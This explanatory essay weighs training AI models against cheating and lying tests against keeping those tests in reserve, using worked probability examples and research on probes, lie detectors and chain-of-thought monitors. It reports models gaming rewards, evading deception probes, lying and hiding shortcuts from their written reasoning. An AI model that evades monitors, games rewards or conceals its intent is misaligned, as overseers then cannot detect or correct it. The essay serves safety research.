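Developers who have a test for cheating or lying can add it to the loss or reward, or use it only to check the finished model. Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that these two uses have very different results. The 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts and builds on his argument. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. In this debate, a model is aligned if it does what its developers intend, even when nobody is checking.

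### Discarding the models that fail

Suppose developers have a long list of training ideas, and 10% of them would produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developers pick an idea at random, train a model and run the test at the end. If the model fails, they discard it and try another idea. For every 1,000 models trained this way, the expected results are:

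| | Trained | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100 | 90 |
| Misaligned | 900 | 90 |

Half of the passing models are aligned. By Bayes' rule,

P(aligned | pass) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

Keeping only the models that pass the test has raised the chance of an aligned model from 10% to 50%. Only 18% of models pass, so the developers need 5.6 training runs on average to get one that does.

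Now suppose they instead change the loss to penalise models that fail the test. MacDermott assumes the test is easy to satisfy without being aligned, so any misaligned model that fails has nearly the same parameters as a misaligned one that passes. Gradient descent may then make the small change needed to pass and leave the model misaligned. If all 1,000 models end up passing, only 100 are aligned, and the chance that a passing model is aligned is back to 10%.

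The 50% follows mathematically from the assumptions, because retrying until a model passes amounts to drawing at random from the models that pass. The 10% is a conjecture about gradient descent, and MacDermott acknowledges that nobody can be sure how the penalty would change training. An aligned model might be just as close as the misaligned one that passes. And if the rest of the loss favours the failing model by 10 units, a penalty of 1 unit will change little.

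MacDermott compares the two methods to two ways of giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. A donor who stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence will probably find a French speaker. If the donor first puts up a poster with the sentence and the prize, the money will probably go to someone who looked up the translation.

### Objections to the 50% figure

The calculation assumes that developers learn nothing from a failure, but they look at the scores and adjust their next attempt, which is how hyperparameter searches become overtuned. Suppose their adjustments leave the share of aligned models at 10% but raise the pass rate of misaligned models from 10% to 30%. Then 270 misaligned models pass for every 90 aligned ones, and a passing model has a 25% chance of being aligned. MacDermott accepts that developers can overfit a validation score but considers this a much smaller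 problem in practice than overfitting by gradient descent. The studies of Kaggle and ImageNet support this view for accuracy, but they did not involve models that might behave differently when tested.

Training ideas may also succeed or fail together, since the same few people may have thought of them and most use similar networks. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with 20% of ideas working, or hard, with none working. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But developers who keep retrying will eventually get a pass in the hard case too, always with a misaligned model. In the easy case, 69% of passing models are aligned, so the overall chance of ending up with an aligned model is about 35%. If the first pass comes after ten failures, the chance is only 19%, because so many failures suggest that alignment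 is hard.

Selection also achieves little if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. In MacDermott's example, 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely as misaligned models to pass the test, so a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Passing five such tests with independent errors would raise this to 24%.

### When training on the test works better

A reply to MacDermott wrote Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

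odds after selection = base odds × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

The fraction is the test's likelihood ratio. In MacDermott's example the base odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds after selection are 1 to 1. Training on the test will usually lower the likelihood ratio, but it can also change the base odds, as noted in the reply. Training is the better choice if it raises the base odds by a larger factor than it lowers the likelihood ratio.

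| Use of the test | Base rate | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Passing models that are aligned | Average runs per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept for checking | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| In the loss, base rate unchanged | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1 |
| In the loss, base rate raised to 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 1 |
| In the loss, test still somewhat useful | 40% | 90% | 45% | 57% | 1.6 |

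With a base rate of 60%, the developers do better than with selection, even though the test has become useless as a check. The reply suggests that this could happen if they apply the test early, while the model is too weak to fake a good result, and if the values it learns then persist. It offers no experiment showing that they would persist. Training on a poor test can also lower the base rate. For example, penalising every mistake a model admits may favour models that never admit any.

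The choice also depends on how many training runs the developers can do. If they can do only one and keep the test for checking, there is an 82% chance that the model will fail. A failed model has about a 1% chance of being aligned, so they would have to abandon it or knowingly release a model that is almost certainly misaligned. If they instead raised the base rate of alignment to 60% by training on the test, they would be more likely to have an aligned model, but the test would not detect the misalignment in the other 40% of cases.

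### Training on some measures and reserving others

Developers can combine the two approaches if they have more than one test. Suppose they train on one test, which raises the base rate to 60% and makes that test useless. They reserve another, which passes 90% of aligned models:

| Misaligned models that pass the reserved test | Passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|
| 10% | 93% |
| 50% | 73% |
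| 90% | 60% |

Training on one behaviour test and reserving a second for checking works better than doing either alone, as long as the reserved test still detects misaligned models well. The reserved test adds nothing if training on the first has also taught misaligned models to pass the second.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends this kind of division. It borrows an argument from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, that all alignment training already relies on proxies, such as a reward model's ratings, so developers have to choose which ones to train on. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, another essay from 2026, likewise accepts training on any measure, as long as developers keep others that are uncorrelated with it for validation. Its title refers to a rule from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants developers to train only on a model's final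 output and never on a technique for inspecting how the model produced it.

Uncorrelated measures may be hard to find. Two measures can miss the same misbehaviour, or training on one can make the other less accurate, as happened with related translation metrics. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* considers this more of a danger for monitors that read a model's written reasoning, because they all depend on the same text. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activations, offer more variety because developers can train them on different data, attach them to different layers and fit new ones after the model is trained. Nanda is less worried about training against a fixed probe than about updating the probe every 100 steps, which might leave the model without any internal signal for a new probe to find. In one set of experiments, however, retraining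 the probes periodically made little difference to how honest the models became.

The essays' critics mostly want a stricter rule about what to keep out of training. Daniel Kokotajlo sees no reason in principle to train on behaviour but not on reasoning. However, Kokotajlo insists that developers keep some test that they never train on, along with anything remotely similar to it, and thinks written reasoning is the best candidate. The researcher Bronson Schoen objects that companies tend to assume a training method is harmless until somebody proves that it teaches models to hide misbehaviour. Schoen argues that companies should have to show that it does not.

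*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* goes further than most and considers it plausible that developers could train on every available measure if the measures were varied enough, because honest behaviour might then be easier to learn than dishonest behaviour that satisfies them all. The limited evidence for this includes an experiment in which Anthropic rewarded a model for inserting hidden flaws in code. The model got better at this when a monitor checked either its output or its reasoning, but not when monitors checked both. Even if training on every measure worked, developers would have no independent way to confirm it.

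Developers can also use a test without penalising the model. If a monitor detects a model exploiting a faulty task, they can repair the task or leave that attempt out of the training data. They can also work out which general principle the model violated and train it on examples of reasoning about that principle. The essay predicts that this last method would produce less hidden misbehaviour than a penalty, but cites no direct comparison.

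### Training with lie detectors

Experiments with lie detectors show that training on a test can make a model more honest, but only under some conditions. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used the output of a detector based on a model's activations to help label pairs of truthful and deceptive responses. Raters in this setting preferred a lie to the truth unless it was detected.

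Models trained with GRPO and a detector that caught less than about 70% of lies learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. Models lied less than 25% of the time if the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, if a strong KL penalty kept them close to an honest starting point, or if they were trained with DPO, which trains directly on a fixed set of labelled pairs.

The lie detector's accuracy matters for the same reason as it does in catching cheats on programming tasks. If an undetected lie earns one point more than the truth and a detected lie earns c points less, telling the truth earns more on average only if the detector catches more than 1 / (1 + c) of lies, which is 75% if c is one third and 50% if c is 1. A threshold found in one experiment may therefore not apply to another with different rewards. The calculation also assumes that the detector stays equally accurate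 throughout training, which it may not. Cundy and Gleave examined their detector's response to one example by hand and found that it depended mainly on whether the statement was true, but partly on irrelevant features.

*The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, is relevant to MacDermott's conjecture about gradient descent. In methods such as GRPO, a probe's score affects the update only through the reward, which scales the gradient of each response's log-probability. The paper proves that the update therefore contains no derivative of the probe, so it does not directly push the activations towards values that satisfy the probe. Training can still reinforce any sampled response that scores well, including a dishonest one.

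The team trained four models on programming tasks that offered a shortcut, and penalised deception detected by probes. Some models learned to avoid the penalty while still cheating. Larger penalties for detected deception and for KL divergence from the original model made honest solutions much more likely. When both penalties were large enough, the honest models passed as many tests as models trained with no incentive to cheat.

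The study also found that a probe kept for checking can lose accuracy without any training against it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a task that rewarded cheating lowered the AUC of general deception probes from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. Adding a probe to the reward did not make the drop worse. A new probe trained on examples from the task itself still separated cheating from honest work perfectly, so developers may be able to replace a failing probe if they have reliably labelled examples of the misbehaviour.

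*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes two other studies with encouraging results. In one, a penalty from a probe that was about 80% accurate eliminated reward hacking on programming problems. It worked better than a 90% accurate monitor made by adding errors to the true labels, though there were signs of evasion in a minority of runs. In the other, Prasad and colleagues rewarded a model for correcting or withdrawing false claims. Their probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so changes in the trained model's own activations could not affect the reward. When used with the system of probes, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original, and the probes remained accurate after training.

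In that task, a model could easily find honest answers by stating what it knew and admitting ignorance otherwise. In an experiment by Gupta and Jenner, the reward explicitly required the behaviour that the probe was meant to detect, so no honest response could score well, and the models learned to evade some kinds of probe.

### Penalties on written reasoning

In the small training run where signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well as its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) says that language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

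Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement. But if the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In the passage Cheng quotes, Google compares this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the penalty and mentions of hacking stayed about constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions in the first run.

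An earlier OpenAI study, *CoT Monitoring* (2025), found that adding a reasoning monitor to the reward made agents more capable and better aligned when optimisation was light. With too much optimisation, the agents kept cheating but hid their intent. The monitor was given the agents' reasoning but not their actions, and a monitor with both might have given a better result.

Accidentally grading a model's reasoning does not always do visible damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case at OpenAI in which graders saw models' reasoning during training. A score for how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and found no effect on the score, but it did not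 do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence that the error did little harm to monitoring.

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes the earlier research as inconsistent. To explain this, Kaufmann and colleagues divide the reward into one part for the output and another for the reasoning in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*. They predicted that reasoning would become less informative if the two parts conflict, stay about as informative if they are unrelated, and become more informative if they support each other. Their experiments confirmed that conflicting rewards make reasoning harder to monitor.

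This could explain the difference between the two companies' results. In Google's run, a model could gain reward by taking a shortcut and lose it by writing about the shortcut, so the two parts of the reward conflicted. In OpenAI's case, access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards, so there was little pressure to change it. By the same logic, a reward for clear writing may be much safer than a penalty for mentioning misbehaviour.

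### Keeping reasoning in reserve

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training only on a model's outputs can still make its reasoning less reliable as a check, although two changes to the training method reduced the problem. Developers therefore need to measure whether a test they kept out of training still works afterwards, for example by planting known misbehaviour and counting how often the test catches it.

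They also have to keep the test out of training in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed models' reasoning to the training signal. One went unnoticed for a long time and affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected fewer training episodes for Opus 4.6. The reasoning of Opus 4 was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

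Written reasoning may become less useful as a check even if developers avoid such errors. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write when they do. Better pretraining and some architecture changes made models better at solving problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more capable.
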